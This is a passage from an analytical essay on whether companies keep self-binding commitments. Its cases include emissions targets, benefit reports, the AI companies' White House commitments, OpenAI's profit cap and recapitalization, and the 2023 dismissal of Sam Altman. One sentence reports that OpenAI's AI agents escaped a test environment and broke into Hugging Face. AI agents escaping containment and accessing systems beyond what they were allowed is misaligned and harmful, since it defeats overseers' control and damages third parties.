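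Shareholders submitted formal proposals about carrying out the statement at 26 companies, and all 26 companies opposed them. Most replied that signing had not required them to change anything. Bebchuk and Tallarita also found no company that tied directors' pay to the welfare of employees, customers or communities, while most paid directors partly in stock.

Joshua Bolten, the Roundtable's president, wrote on the first anniversary that companies had kept their commitments, and both he and the Society for Corporate Governance disputed what Bebchuk and Tallarita had inferred from the missing board approvals. The statement's own wording supports a better defense. The Business Roundtable's *Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation* says that the old language about serving shareholders "does not accurately describe" how the signatories already try to run their companies. Holly Gregory, a lawyer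 who advised the Roundtable on the wording, told Fortune (2019) that the statement was consistent with existing law and implied no change in directors' duties. If the chief executives were only describing what they already did, they had no need to ask their boards, and unchanged guidelines do not show that they broke a promise.

This defense works, but it concedes that the statement was never a constraint. A description of present conduct forbids nothing, so *c* is zero and there is nothing to keep or break. The defense also leaves a wide gap under the marketing test, because the Roundtable had announced that it was redefining the purpose of a corporation, and one member called the statement "transformative," while companies told their own shareholders that nothing had changed.

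However, Bebchuk and Tallarita studied documents, and a company can treat its workers better without changing its guidelines. Their evidence is strong on whether the signatories thought they had bound themselves but much weaker on how employees and suppliers fared.

Companies may fail to report on their social performance even when the law requires it. Most American states that let companies register as benefit corporations, a category that includes Delaware's public benefit corporation, require them to publish a yearly report assessing their social performance against an outside standard. For *An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, Murray (2015) looked in July 2014 for these reports from every benefit corporation formed by the end of 2012 in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia. Of 123 companies, 100 were still active, and only eight had a report.

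Murray had expected between 30% and 60% to comply. Murray searched, page by page, the websites of the 76 active companies that had them, and contacted the other 24 within a week so that word would not spread and prompt companies to write reports in a hurry. Two replied, and both admitted they had no report. Leaving out the 22 that never answered would raise the compliance rate only to about 10%.

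The low figure is probably not evidence of bad faith. The companies were young, and some may have existed only on paper. One manager seemed to believe, wrongly, that a company without revenue was exempt. Companies also gained little by skipping the report, since nobody has to audit it and at least one suitable standard is free. But most states set no specific penalty for failing to publish, and customers cannot sue. Both *c* and *k* were therefore close to zero, and companies may then break a promise simply because nobody remembers it. Murray's sample is also small and early, and Murray expected compliance to rise as news of the findings spread.

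### What companies did when a promise came due

A company can publish a target for cutting emissions and do nothing about it for years, but in the final year it either meets the target or misses it. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) examined 1,041 companies with targets that ended in 2020. Of these, 88 missed their targets, and another 320 (31%) stopped reporting on them without giving an outcome. The remaining 633 (about 61%) did neither.

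The failure rate was about 8% if all 320 companies with unknown outcomes met their targets, and 39% if all of them missed. The true rate is likely to be nearer 39%, because a company that has hit a target usually announces it. The pandemic also reduced travel and industrial output in 2020, which must have made some targets easier to meet than companies had expected.

Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that the Finnish airline Finnair did not mention its 2020 climate target in its financial statements for that year. By then, Finnair had set new targets of roughly halving its emissions by 2025 and reaching net zero by 2045. A company that replaces a missed target with a stricter and more distant one may be correcting a plan that was too modest, or it may be putting off the deadline indefinitely. Applying the loosening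 test would require knowing whether Finnair explained the change and whether it kept the next target when that came due.

Companies that missed their emissions targets faced almost no consequences. The press covered only three of the 88 that failed, and Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction from the stock market, the media, environmental ratings or shareholders' proposals. By contrast, an earlier version of the study, *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, found that media sentiment and environmental scores both improved significantly when companies first reported their 2020 targets. In a summary with the same title, Jiang and colleagues add that journalists were more likely to rely on what companies disclosed about their own results than to investigate independently, so a company could avoid most bad publicity by not disclosing a missed target.

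Climate targets remain popular despite the lack of a penalty for missing them. *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026) reports that 84% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, disclosed a climate target in 2025, and considers many of these targets at risk.

Researchers can rarely observe what happens when a commitment becomes easier to escape for many companies at once, but an American rule change in 2007 let them see roughly that. Foreign companies that register with the SEC accept disclosure rules that are often stricter than those at home, which can reassure investors that insiders will not take the company's money for themselves. For years, leaving was hard because a company generally had to get down to fewer than 300 American shareholders before it could stop reporting. The new rule let companies leave if American trading made up no more than 5% of their worldwide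 volume, which corresponds to a sudden drop in *k* in the model.

Craig Doidge, Andrew Karolyi and René Stulz concluded in *Why Do Foreign Firms Leave U.S. Equity Markets?* (2010) that companies left because they no longer needed outside money to grow. On average, share prices fell when companies announced they were leaving. When the SEC adopted the rule, prices also reacted worse at companies where insiders had more scope to enrich themselves than at companies for which American regulation was especially expensive. Investors seem to have feared what managers would do with their freedom. But share prices reflect only investors' expectations, and many companies had a legitimate reason to leave, since a 2002 law had made American registration considerably more expensive.

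A company that submits to strict rules while it is raising money and opts out of them once it has enough looks very much like a signaler, but observers could not have known this from its conduct while it still needed the money.

### Ben & Jerry's and the guardians investors could not remove

Unlike the promises described so far, Unilever's promise to Ben & Jerry's came with an independent board that had the power to enforce it. When Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought the American ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to leave the social mission to this board, whose members would choose their own successors. Unilever kept control of finances and operations.

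The arrangement led to open conflict. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. In response, Unilever sold the Israeli business the next year to a local licensee, which could continue those sales. Ben & Jerry's sued, and the two sides settled, but Fortune (2026) describes a later accusation that Unilever dismissed the brand's chief executive, David Stever, for supporting its political activism.

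Fried and Reiter call the members of such a board "self-appointed mission guardians" and argue that giving them power over investors' money builds a conflict into the company. A guardian who loses nothing when profits fall has little reason to look for the cheapest way to serve the mission. They found only one company that had used such guardians before OpenAI and Anthropic, Ben & Jerry's, and in their summary they call the result a "spectacular failure."

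Whether the agreement failed depends on what the board was for. For Unilever's shareholders, a subsidiary that picks public fights with its owner is a bad investment. But the agreement did constrain Unilever. The board opposed things Unilever wanted to do, and Unilever would not still have been fighting it in public more than two decades after the purchase if the board had no real power.

The case is weak evidence about sincerity, because Unilever accepted the constraint to buy a popular brand, not to restrain itself. The founders and directors of Ben & Jerry's were binding someone else, much as Seip would have expected. The case is more informative about amendment, because Unilever could keep ice cream on sale in the disputed territory without rewriting the agreement, by selling the business there. A complete amendment test therefore has to cover both the vote needed to change the text and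 the powers that surround a constraint, such as the power to hire the chief executive, sell a subsidiary or withhold money.

There is only one earlier case, so nobody can say how often guardians of this kind fail, and that case differs from those of AI developers. Unilever had many other brands to earn its profits, while the guardians at an AI developer can affect the whole company. Anthropic's investors also have an agreed way to remove a troublesome board, which Unilever lacked.

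### How often companies keep promises, and what carries over to AI

The rate at which companies kept their promises varied widely. At least 61% neither missed nor abandoned their emissions targets, 48% used their incentive plans, and 8% published their benefit reports. An average of these figures would be meaningless, partly because researchers tend to study promises that they already suspect are empty. It is fair to conclude only that when a promise has no enforcer and outsiders have trouble seeing the result, it is common for a third or more of companies not to carry it out.

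Even a reliable abandonment rate would not be enough to determine how many companies were sincere. Companies never used 52% of the incentive plans. If sincere companies abandon 30% of their promises and signaling companies abandon 80%, as in the earlier illustration, then 56% of these companies were sincere. If the rates are 10% and 60%, only 16% were. Both pairs of rates fit the data exactly, so choosing between them requires evidence about motives, which none of these studies collected.

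Some differences suggest that AI developers will keep their promises less reliably than these companies did. Incentive plans, buybacks and American registration were promises to shareholders, who stood to gain if managers kept them and could vote or sell their shares if managers did not. A constraint that protects the public from an AI developer usually costs its shareholders money, so the people with the most power over the company may press it to break the promise. The sums are also much larger. An executive who accepts an incentive plan risks part of one salary, while a developer that delays a model may lose billions of dollars in sales and fall behind its competitors.

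Other differences favor the AI developers. Only three of the companies that failed their emissions targets made the news, whereas reporters follow the leading AI companies daily. Many of these companies' engineers care about safety, can see what happens inside and could easily find another job, which gives *b* a firmer basis than a ratings agency's approval. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that the same employees can also work against a constraint when they own a share of future profits. Some AI developers also wrote their constraints into charters. Murray's results are a reason not to rely too much on legal form, but a charter clause that someone is motivated to enforce is a stronger constraint than a report that nobody reads.

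In 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to make voluntary commitments, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Apple joined in 2024. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into a scoring rubric and graded each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The top six were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which each scored at least 60%. These six made up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group.

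OpenAI's 83% score reflects only what Wang and colleagues could find, so it is not necessarily the share of promises the company kept. A company that published a great deal would score well, and one that tested its models thoroughly but told nobody would score badly. Vague wording made grading harder because it was often unclear what a company had to do to satisfy a commitment. The scores also don't measure what a company gave up to comply. A developer that already tested its models before 2023 could earn full marks for testing without giving up anything more.

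Wang and colleagues trace much of the uncertainty to the design of the commitments. The companies made their promises to the White House in public, but nobody set up a way to monitor whether they kept them or to inform the public. More than two years later, outsiders still could not tell how far many of the companies had followed through. In 2024 the White House obtained a second set of commitments, on sexual images made or shared without consent, which did include some of the safeguards Wang and colleagues recommend.

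## OpenAI's profit cap and nonprofit control

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with no shareholders or products. Its founding certificate, included in its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) with California's charity registry, dedicated its property "irrevocably" to charitable purposes and barred private persons from sharing in its income or assets. OpenAI also told the IRS that it did not plan to develop commercial products or enter joint ventures with for-profit companies, according to The Himalayan Times.

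The nonprofit's bylaws made the directors its only members, so outsiders had no vote. The directors elected and removed one another, and only they could amend the bylaws. The outside check was the attorney general, who under Delaware law represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity," according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

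### The cap and when it would matter

OpenAI's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans, benefits everyone. By March 2019 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and they knew of no existing legal form that would let them raise the money and still protect the mission. OpenAI (2019) announced a new for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their investment. Any profit beyond the limits for investors and employees would go to the nonprofit.

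The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it at one time, and only directors without a stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI LP was therefore more constrained than an ordinary start-up but much less constrained than the 2015 charity, which had renounced commercial products altogether.

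TechCrunch pointed out at the time that the cap would apply to a $10 million first-round investment only after it had returned $1 billion. How much the company must be worth for that to happen depends on the price the investor paid. If the company was worth $1 billion when the investor bought in, $10 million bought 1% of it, and the stake would reach the cap when the company was worth $100 billion. Later funding rounds shrink early stakes, so if this one fell to 0.5%, the company would have to be worth $200 billion. With a starting value of $3 billion, the company would have to be worth $300 billion, or $600 billion if later rounds halved the stake.

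OpenAI's valuation reached $157 billion in October 2024, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee. A year later it was about $500 billion, and in 2026 it reached $852 billion, according to Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn*. Under any of the four assumptions, the 100-fold cap did not limit the first investors' returns for about five years and began to do so between 2024 and 2026. It may have lowered the price of a stake before then, because buyers pay partly for the small chance of an enormous return.

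The cap of 100 times the investment applied only to first-round investors. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which made its deal with OpenAI that July, was not part of that round and that later investors would have different caps. OpenAI negotiated these with each investor separately. The online post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites a 2021 remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the cap was in "single digits now," apparently for new investors. An investor with a cap of eight reaches it once their stake has grown eightfold, so the limit could have mattered much sooner for these investors than for first-round investors.

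In 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. ChatGPT, released in 2022, had greatly increased both investor interest in OpenAI and the company's running costs. If the increase compounds, the first investor's limit of $1 billion becomes about $2.1 billion after four years and $6.2 billion after ten. The cap would then limit only investors whose stakes grow faster than 20% a year. *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* notes that OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. In 2019 OpenAI had told the public to expect lower multiples in future rounds.

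### The plan to end nonprofit control

In September 2024, Altman told employees that OpenAI would become a more traditional for-profit company the following year. OpenAI first confirmed the plan publicly in a blog post on December 27, and Fortune (2024) reported that the company's unusual structure was making it harder to raise money. Under the plan, a public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would hire staff and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have no more say over the business than any other minority shareholder.

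In its last two funding rounds, OpenAI had reportedly agreed that investors could take back money if it did not end nonprofit control by certain deadlines. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* puts the amount at $26.6 billion, plus interest. OpenAI's managers thus agreed to a penalty for keeping the company's constraint, whereas Schelling's house buyer arranged a penalty for giving in. Although the investors may have insisted on these terms and OpenAI may have had no other way to get the money, managers who wanted to preserve nonprofit control would have fought the clause hard, and nothing public shows that they did.

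Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review on October 9, 2024, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition rested on "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. In *An Open Letter*, Not For Private Gain argued to both attorneys general that the restructuring would breach the nonprofit's founding certificate and so exceed its legal powers.

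OpenAI had already changed the plan when it sent that reply. On May 5, 2025, it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control of the new corporation. Palazzolo, Mascarenhas and Efrati judged in *What OpenAI's Governance Reversal Means* that this avoided a possibly long conflict with Delaware. OpenAI still planned to remove the profit cap and give holders of profit-sharing units ordinary stock. Altman wrote in a letter to employees that the capped structure had made sense when it looked as if one AGI effort might dominate.

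Growing competition weakens the case for a cap but is not much of a reason to remove it. A cap on a company that might capture much of the world economy protects the public from an extraordinary concentration of wealth, and that protection matters less if a dozen rivals will compete the profits away. But if profits stay modest, the cap costs investors nothing, so removing it benefits them only if OpenAI becomes enormously profitable after all. Advisor Perspectives (2025) expected early backers such as Khosla Ventures, Infosys and Peter Thiel to gain the most.

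### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI completed its recapitalization on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The two attorneys general did not object, but they attached conditions. OpenAI's signed agreement with the California Department of Justice, the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), sets out how the foundation controls the business.

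The foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, which gives its board the sole power to appoint the corporation's directors and the power to remove them. The corporation also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, or create new shares that vote on directors. On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may not sit on the corporation's board, and within a year one more foundation director also had to be off that board.

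California also secured regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders, annual public reports on the mission, and the right to hire experts at the foundation's expense. The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing.

Not For Private Gain compared the old structure, the first plan and the outcome. The main differences are these:

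| | 2019 to October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the whole business | A minority shareholder's powers | Appointment and removal of directors, approval of safety decisions |
| Decisions in which the mission comes first | All | None | Safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly worth about $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
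| Attorneys general's oversight | The whole business, through the nonprofit | Almost none | The nonprofit's remaining powers and the signed conditions |

The conditions leave some ways around the constraint. The foundation's board may give up the Class N shares, and California gets notice of changes that weaken Class N rights but cannot veto them. An attorney general could still sue directors who betrayed the charity. Shareholders can also dismiss the corporation's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain criticizes the conditions for not putting the mission first in other decisions where profit may conflict with it, such as those about lobbying.

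None of the conditions preserved the cap on investors' returns, but the states did protect the value of the nonprofit's claim, as they judged it. They required that the nonprofit be treated fairly in the exchange, and Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis to analyze the terms.

### What the nonprofit gave up and received

OpenAI defends the change on two grounds. The first is that the old form could not raise enough capital. In a 2024 open letter quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), OpenAI wrote, "We realized building [artificial general intelligence] will require far more resources." Its spending commitments support this claim. As part of the recapitalization, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft (Fortune, 2025), and few investors would finance purchases on that scale for a capped return.

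Critics answer that the mission never required OpenAI to build AGI itself. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles that predates the 2019 partnership, promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start assisting it if that project comes close to AGI first. If the goal is for AGI to benefit everyone, no matter who builds it, the need to keep up with rivals does not automatically justify removing a safeguard. OpenAI can reply that a laboratory without money has no influence over how anyone builds AGI. That may be true, but the same reply would justify removing almost any constraint that investors disliked.

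OpenAI also argues that the foundation gained a very valuable stake. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a tax filing that the New York Times obtained. According to the filing, the nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. That made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. A board advised by independent financial experts had approved the terms unanimously.

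Whether this was a good exchange for the nonprofit depends on how profitable OpenAI becomes. Let *C* be the most that capped investors and employees could receive, and *T* the total the company eventually pays out. Leaving aside its small ordinary stake, the nonprofit would have received *T* − *C* under the old structure, or nothing if *T* was below *C*. It now receives 26% of *T*, unless later share issues dilute its stake. The new structure therefore gives the nonprofit more only if *T* is less than about 1.35 times *C*.

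If *C* is $1 trillion and OpenAI pays out $800 billion in total, the old claim is worth nothing and the new stake is worth $208 billion. If OpenAI pays out $5 trillion instead, the old claim is worth $4 trillion and the new stake $1.3 trillion. The foundation gave up most of what it would have received from an extreme success in exchange for a large share of an ordinary one. Yet the possibility of extreme success was the reason for the cap. In 2019, OpenAI said that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and employees.

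The warrant would return some of that gain by giving the foundation more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. At that price, OpenAI would be worth over $5 trillion even if it issued no new stock. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI has disclosed neither the number of shares involved nor the details of the old caps, so outsiders can't tell whether the public lost. It also raises the concern that the warrant rewards the foundation for speed when caution might serve the public better.

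The reported 20% annual increase in the caps complicates the critics' case. At that rate, a *C* of $1 trillion would grow to about $15 trillion in 15 years, and a company that paid out $5 trillion would owe the nonprofit nothing above the caps. If the reports were right, the nonprofit's old claim had lost much of its value before the attorneys general began to negotiate over it.

### The trial and the first year of the new structure

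Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning the nonprofit mission. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the nonprofit $150 billion, and he wanted Altman and Brockman removed. When the recapitalization was accepted, Musk's lawyer said the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct," according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

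A jury rejected the suit in May 2026, so Musk won neither the money nor the removals he sought (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict did not establish that OpenAI had kept its promises or that the recapitalization served the mission, because a plaintiff can also lose such a case by suing too late or by having no promise he can personally enforce. The conditions set by the attorneys general stayed in force. Musk also had a competitor's interest in the outcome, since he owned xAI, which changed its own legal form during the litigation. That interest had made him look like a promising enforcer, but his suit failed, which leaves enforcement to the two states.

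The trial did produce evidence about nonprofit control. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had twice formally requested delays to model releases and had met no pushback. Its requests for more information had also delayed other models. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen had earlier called nonprofit control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because, he argued, the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. He overlooked the board's dismissal of Altman in 2023, though Altman soon returned.

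Not For Private Gain (2026) welcomed this testimony but found little other sign of independent oversight. It found no staff working for the committee, whose members are part-time directors. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the foundation a "grantmaking organization." In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outsiders still do not know whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to contain the agents.

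On September 9, 2026, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as its second director without a seat on the corporation's board, meeting the deadline for doing so. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocates' assessment of the first year, notes that the other nine of the foundation's eleven directors serve on both boards. These nine therefore supervise decisions that they also make as directors of the corporation.

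In June 2026, OpenAI took a first step toward selling shares to the public, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the foundation's Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights will remain in force after a listing.

### Who kept nonprofit control in place

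In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control, and OpenAI and Delaware describe the reversal differently. OpenAI's *Our structure* refers to nearly a year of "constructive dialogue" with the attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice states that the first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, and that OpenAI changed it after "engagement and prompting" by the two officials. The order of events supports Delaware's account. OpenAI announced the plan, had financial reasons to carry it out, and dropped it while two regulators with the power to sue were examining it.

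OpenAI's leaders may also have had a self-interested reason to keep some control with the nonprofit. The Financial Times reported in February 2025, three months before the reversal, that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk. Since most directors sit on both boards, Not For Private Gain warns that the power to appoint directors could strengthen them against large shareholders such as Microsoft. Keeping control for that reason would be closer to entrenchment than to self-binding.

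The founders of 2015 deserve some credit for choosing a charity and irrevocably dedicating its property to charitable purposes, which gave the attorneys general a right to intervene. In the model's terms, they set the cost of repeal, *k*, high enough to stop a later management that had $26.6 billion at stake. Altman and Brockman were among those founders, so they helped build the constraint they later tried to escape. Self-binding is meant for this situation, whether or not the founders had it in mind.

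### Results of the four tests

On the cost test, the two formal delays are the best evidence in OpenAI's favor. A delayed release usually loses sales, and OpenAI seems to have gained no publicity from these delays, because they came to light in court. But their length, dates and causes are unknown. If they happened after October 2025, managers had little choice, since the committee's power was by then part of an agreement with the state. There is no comparable episode for the cap. OpenAI raised money under it for more than five years. Capped stakes probably sold for less than uncapped ones would have, but the cap also gave OpenAI a reputation that helped with hiring. No public evidence shows that OpenAI lost more by keeping the cap than it gained.

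The cap clearly fails the loosening test. OpenAI reportedly agreed to raise it before it had cost the first investors anything, and removed it around the time it would have. The model predicts this pattern for signaling. The removal could be an honest correction, given Altman's argument about competition, but OpenAI put nothing equally strict in its place, since neither the 26% stake nor the warrant limits what investors can earn. The result for nonprofit control is mixed. Under pressure from investors, OpenAI tried to end it, but kept a narrower version after the states pushed back. The years of resistance fit drift better than signaling, although the 2019 partnership shows the loosening began early.

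The amendment test shows the sharpest difference between the profit cap and nonprofit control. The cap was a term in contracts between OpenAI and its investors, and both sides gained from relaxing it because investors could earn more and OpenAI could raise money more easily. The nonprofit lost out, but its consent came from the board that also controlled the business. The 2019 rule that only directors without a stake could vote on conflicts was a real protection, but it did not stop the board from unanimously approving the cap's removal. Ending nonprofit control, however, meant getting past two attorneys general, who gained nothing from it. Today the foundation's board could surrender the Class N shares on its own after giving California 21 days' notice, so nonprofit control still depends heavily on whether the states are willing to sue.

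OpenAI marketed the arrangement fairly candidly in its 2019 announcement. It disclosed that it negotiated caps investor by investor, and it warned that "we may update our implementation as the world changes." Its later descriptions were less complete. OpenAI did not announce the reported 20% increase. In 2023 Altman told the US Senate that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern," but the new structure gives the foundation no such right beyond its safety powers and its power over directors. A June 2026 copy of *Our structure* states that the nonprofit has "always" governed and controlled the business, but omits the plan to end that control. It says that the foundation can replace directors at any time, but not that two-thirds of shareholders can also remove them. It presents the "traditional stock" that everyone now holds as a way to align incentives and never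 mentions the profit cap.

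## The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its strongest power over management when it dismissed Sam Altman, but it reinstated him within five days. No other mission-bound board at a leading AI developer has gone as far. Much of what outsiders know about those days comes from testimony and documents in Musk's unsuccessful lawsuit.

### The power and the stated reason

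The board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, were founders who worked at the company. Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner were outsiders. Any four directors could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's approval. Fortune (2023) reported that no director had a financial stake and that no investor had power at board level. But Sutskever did own a stake, as the 2019 rules allowed a minority of directors to do.

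For a long time, there weren't four votes to remove Altman. Sutskever had considered removing him for at least a year, according to 93.5 The Lloyd's report on his trial testimony. He also testified that it had not seemed feasible until several directors left and the majority was no longer obviously friendly to Altman.

On November 16, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, according to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (2026). They announced both decisions the next day and wrote, without giving examples, that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board," which hindered the board in doing its job (TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*).

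### From dismissal to return

Altman testified that the directors refused to give him any details either. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that he warned them a blog post was a terrible way to announce the decision. Brockman, whom the directors had removed from the board, quit the same day. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, had no advance notice, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that nobody gave him a clear reason for the dismissal (The Next Web).

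Within 24 hours, Microsoft had done the legal work for a new subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and any employees who followed them, according to The American Bazaar. On Sunday, November 19, the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. They defended Altman's dismissal as "the only path to advance and defend the mission." Altman decided that evening to join Microsoft.

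Employees then sent the board a letter threatening to leave with Altman. Field counts more than 750 signatures, and Fried and Reiter put the whole staff at 770. Murati signed first. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed, three days after it was announced. Even Shear, whom the directors had chosen, threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

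The employees also had a lot of money at stake. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that investors had been about to buy some of the employees' shares, and that after the dismissal outside investors began to pull out and considered valuing the company's equity at zero.

On November 21, Altman said in a statement published by Microsoft (2023) that he was looking forward to returning. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him resigned (Courthouse News), and D'Angelo stayed. Altman had made their departure a condition of his return, and he discussed possible successors with Microsoft's executives. In one text thread, Microsoft's chief technology officer gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud (GeekWire). Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined the board, and Altman rejoined it in March 2024.

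### What the directors thought they were enforcing

The directors who testified talked mostly about whether Altman had told the board the truth, and less about whether OpenAI was doing something dangerous.

Toner learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. She took this as a sign that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). She attributed the dismissal to a pattern of behavior rather than any single act. The directors also believed that Altman had concealed his interest in OpenAI's startup fund. After Toner co-wrote CSET's paper on costly signals, Altman objected to it and told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. McCauley denied saying so.

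McCauley said the nonprofit board depended on Altman for information about the for-profit business it was mandated to oversee. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* quotes her as saying, "Our primary way to do that was being called into question." If she was right, a chief executive could disable the board's oversight by keeping the directors uninformed, without changing the charter.

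Some of the alleged untruths were about safety reviews. According to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, Altman told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers saw no need for the company's internal safety board to review a new model. Murati testified that he was not telling the truth. Microsoft also released a version of GPT-4 in India before the safety board had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, did not think that model was very risky but wanted the company to get into the habit of following its own rules before its models became more powerful. McCauley similarly testified that the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

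The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust and not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or finances (The Japan Times (2024)). This agrees with the testimony if it means only that the directors did not believe a particular product was dangerous, since none has described such a belief. The conclusion would be misleading if it meant that safety had nothing to do with the decision. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and the two directors who oversaw it, Taylor and Summers, owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back.

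Most plausibly, the directors were defending their ability to supervise the company because they expected to need it later for safety. Murati told Altman during the crisis that the directors did not want his "hand on agi."

It is harder to say whether the directors' case against Altman was fair. According to OpenAI, WilmerHale found that they acted within their discretion but rushed, made no full inquiry and gave Altman no chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal." Toner confirmed that the directors had not heard Altman's side or looked at his personnel file (Field and Lopatto (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Sutskever had written them a 52-page memo, but most of its screenshots came from Murati, and he later admitted that he did not know whether the disputed model had gone through a safety review. Murati called her concerns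 "completely management related." Altman told the jury that he had not tried to deceive anyone.

### Formal and effective control

OpenAI's directors had formal control, the legal right to make a decision, but turned out to lack effective control, the ability to make that decision last.

Nobody broke the charter in November 2023. Altman pointed out at the OpenAI trial that the outgoing board fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) also describes a 2024 podcast clip that Musk's lawyer played to the jury, in which Altman said of the board's legal power to fire him that "in practice it didn't quite work" and called this a governance failure.

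The dismissal failed because OpenAI could not operate without its employees or Microsoft's servers, and the charter gave the board no control over either. A mass resignation is normally a weak threat, because employees who carry it out destroy the value of their own shares. Microsoft's offer to hire them changed this, because they could leave at little cost if they expected Microsoft to make up their losses. Toner testified that the offer "significantly increased the credibility" of their threats and gave Altman more leverage (California Insider). Nadella denied demanding that OpenAI reinstate Altman, according to People Matters. That may well be true, but he had no need to demand it while the offer was open.

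Some employees had reasons other than money for supporting the letter. Campbell signed it because she feared that OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and its staff would end up at Microsoft, which she trusted even less on safety. Murati thought the directors had not followed a trustworthy process. Toner blamed Murati for hiding her own role in the dismissal from the staff and for waiting to see which side would win, without realizing that her own stance would determine the outcome.

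Still, OpenAI put no wax in its rowers' ears. It gave them shares.

### What it would have cost to hold firm

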